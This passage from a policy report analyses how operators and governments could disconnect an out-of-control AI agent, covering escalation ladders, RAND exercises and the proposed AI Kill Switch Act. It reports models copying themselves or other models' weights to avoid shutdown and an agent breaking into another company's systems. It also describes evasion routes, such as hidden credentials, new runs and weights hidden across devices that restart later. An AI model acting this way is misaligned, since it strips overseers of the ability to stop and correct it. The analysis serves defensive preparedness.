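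The conflict is smaller than it looks for the first three rungs, because a developer can usually carry them out itself. It can watch quietly at rung 1 while it prepares rungs 2 and 3, then do both together, so that the agent sees no escalation until it is over. From rung 4 upward, the responders depend on other companies, courts and governments, and a plan that involves so many people is unlikely to stay secret.

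*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to accidental losses of control and to deliberate resistance by an AI. Accidents can happen, for instance, when many agents interact faster than people can follow. For these, the paper recommends automatic circuit breakers that disconnect first and allow a quick reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. For an AI that is deliberately undermining human control, it recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures. People would authorize each measure and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

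This seems backwards if the concern is giving warning. Gruetzemacher describes the deliberate adversary as adapting to the response, so it gains the most from seeing the early steps, whereas warning makes no difference in an accident. The reason for going slowly is that the final measures, shutting down power and industrial production, could hurt billions of people, and no one should leave that to an automatic trigger.

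That reason doesn't apply to an office agent. Everything a single firm can do to its own agent falls within Gruetzemacher's mildest class of response, which is limited to one data center. The paper also describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped its operators but still depends on computers they can identify. If such a period exists, it is a strong reason for operators to do everything they can immediately.

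### RAND's work on emergencies

The research organization RAND has studied how governments and developers would respond if an AI system were out of control on a much larger scale. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible" and rehearse their escalation procedures. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

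People who have to debate whether an agent's behavior is bad enough for full disconnection will tend to try partial disconnection first. A firm could set a threshold in advance, such as fully disconnecting any agent that uses a credential it wasn't given, so that nobody has to make that judgment while the agent is still running.

For *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran a two-hour crisis exercise four times with current and former US officials and policy analysts, who played senior national security officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading around the world.

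In all four runs, the players doubted that the US could shut down the affected systems on a wide scale. They asked for ways to shut down only the riskiest ones, and for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, which they didn't have. They also couldn't settle on a response until they knew who was responsible, because an attack by China and an attack by a rogue AI called for opposite policies. Responding to a rogue AI would require China's help. The players wanted a plan and the means to carry it out before any crisis began.

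These are players' reactions to an invented scenario, so they can't show whether a shutdown would work. But they suggest that people can choose between partial and simultaneous disconnection only if they have prepared for both. The players could only have cut access piecemeal.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined the options that would remain if an AI had already spread worldwide: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, or specialized AI tools to fight it. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult and is unsure whether one of the proposed tools, a kind of digital vermin, could compete successfully with the rogue AI for computing resources. Because the options at this stage are poor, the easier ones available earlier are more valuable.

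### Bills for a mandatory off switch

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to turn their systems off. Under the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use;
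- shut the system down.

The duty would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, though the government could revise these definitions. The firm with the email agent would be exempt, but the developer of the agent's model probably wouldn't. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act, and ignoring the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

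Sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down would count as such an incident even if it caused no damage. An agent's getting around a revoked credential might also count, because the bill covers systems that alter safety restrictions without authorization.

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, but those agents were taking a test when they broke in. The definition doesn't make clear whether an agent is still in structured testing once it has left the sandbox and entered another company's systems, and a company could argue that it is.

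The bill leans toward gradual escalation. Lieu describes its approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", and the bill tells the government to consider a graduated framework that begins with slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities. It also requires the company to notify users and operators of an order as soon as practicable. An agent that reads its user's email could learn of its own shutdown that way. But the bill doesn't require the notice to come first, so a company could stop the system and then tell people. The bill also requires the company to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators, which it could likewise do after stopping the system.

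Moran has separately proposed that developers report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Prompt reports might help as much as the kill switch itself, because few published cases show what an agent did after losing access.

### What defeats a simultaneous cut

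Operators can't revoke a credential they don't know about. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes a company that sells a kill switch for agents as promising that its "kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". The product blocks the credentials the agent needs, so the promise can hold only if the list of those credentials is complete.

CISA's SolarWinds guidance says that an agency that can't confirm that all its credential activity was legitimate should act as if the intruder had the most powerful credentials on the affected server. For the email agent, that means changing every password in every file it could open, even if there is no sign that it read them. This is tedious, but it would have closed the sixth route in the example.

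Even when the list is complete, operators may overlook other runs, as OpenAI did in July. The developer has an advantage over the firm here because it can stop the model from producing output, which halts every run that depends on its servers, whatever credentials those runs hold. Only ordinary programs that the agents left behind would keep running.

Even cutting all access at once doesn't stop a copy running on somebody else's machines. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, but say that some agents "seem to be able to transfer rapidly to almost any device". They think disconnection is unlikely to work on those agents.

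Tests so far show models trying to copy themselves or other models. Somani and colleagues listed autonomous replication among the warning signs researchers had found by July 2025. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said in a statement supporting the kill switch bill that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights in the peer-preservation experiments.

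Copying a file inside a simulated company is much easier than keeping the copy running outside one. The copy needs powerful hardware, software to run it, and someone to pay for it or an account to steal. The email agent probably can't even make a copy, because its model's weights are on the developer's servers and it has no access to them. If it can find a working key to the developer's service, it can more easily start a new run and pass on its notes and instructions. The new run would be the same model with the same task, and the firm might not know it existed. The developer could stop it by canceling the key, but only if someone realized the agent had used it.

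Gruetzemacher imagines a more patient adversary, which splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. When the program detects that people are relaxing their emergency measures, it restarts the AI. This is a thought experiment and would require remarkable planning, but even with ordinary agents, restoring access before finding out what the agent left behind can undo the whole disconnection.

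Operators can rely less on a complete list of an agent's access if that access ends by default. If every credential lasts an hour unless a person or a separate system renews it, a forgotten one will expire. Gruetzemacher similarly says that circuit breakers should disconnect if anything tampers with them. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only while they hold a valid license. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says that they would need hardening against determined attempts to get around them, and that countries would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip required a license.
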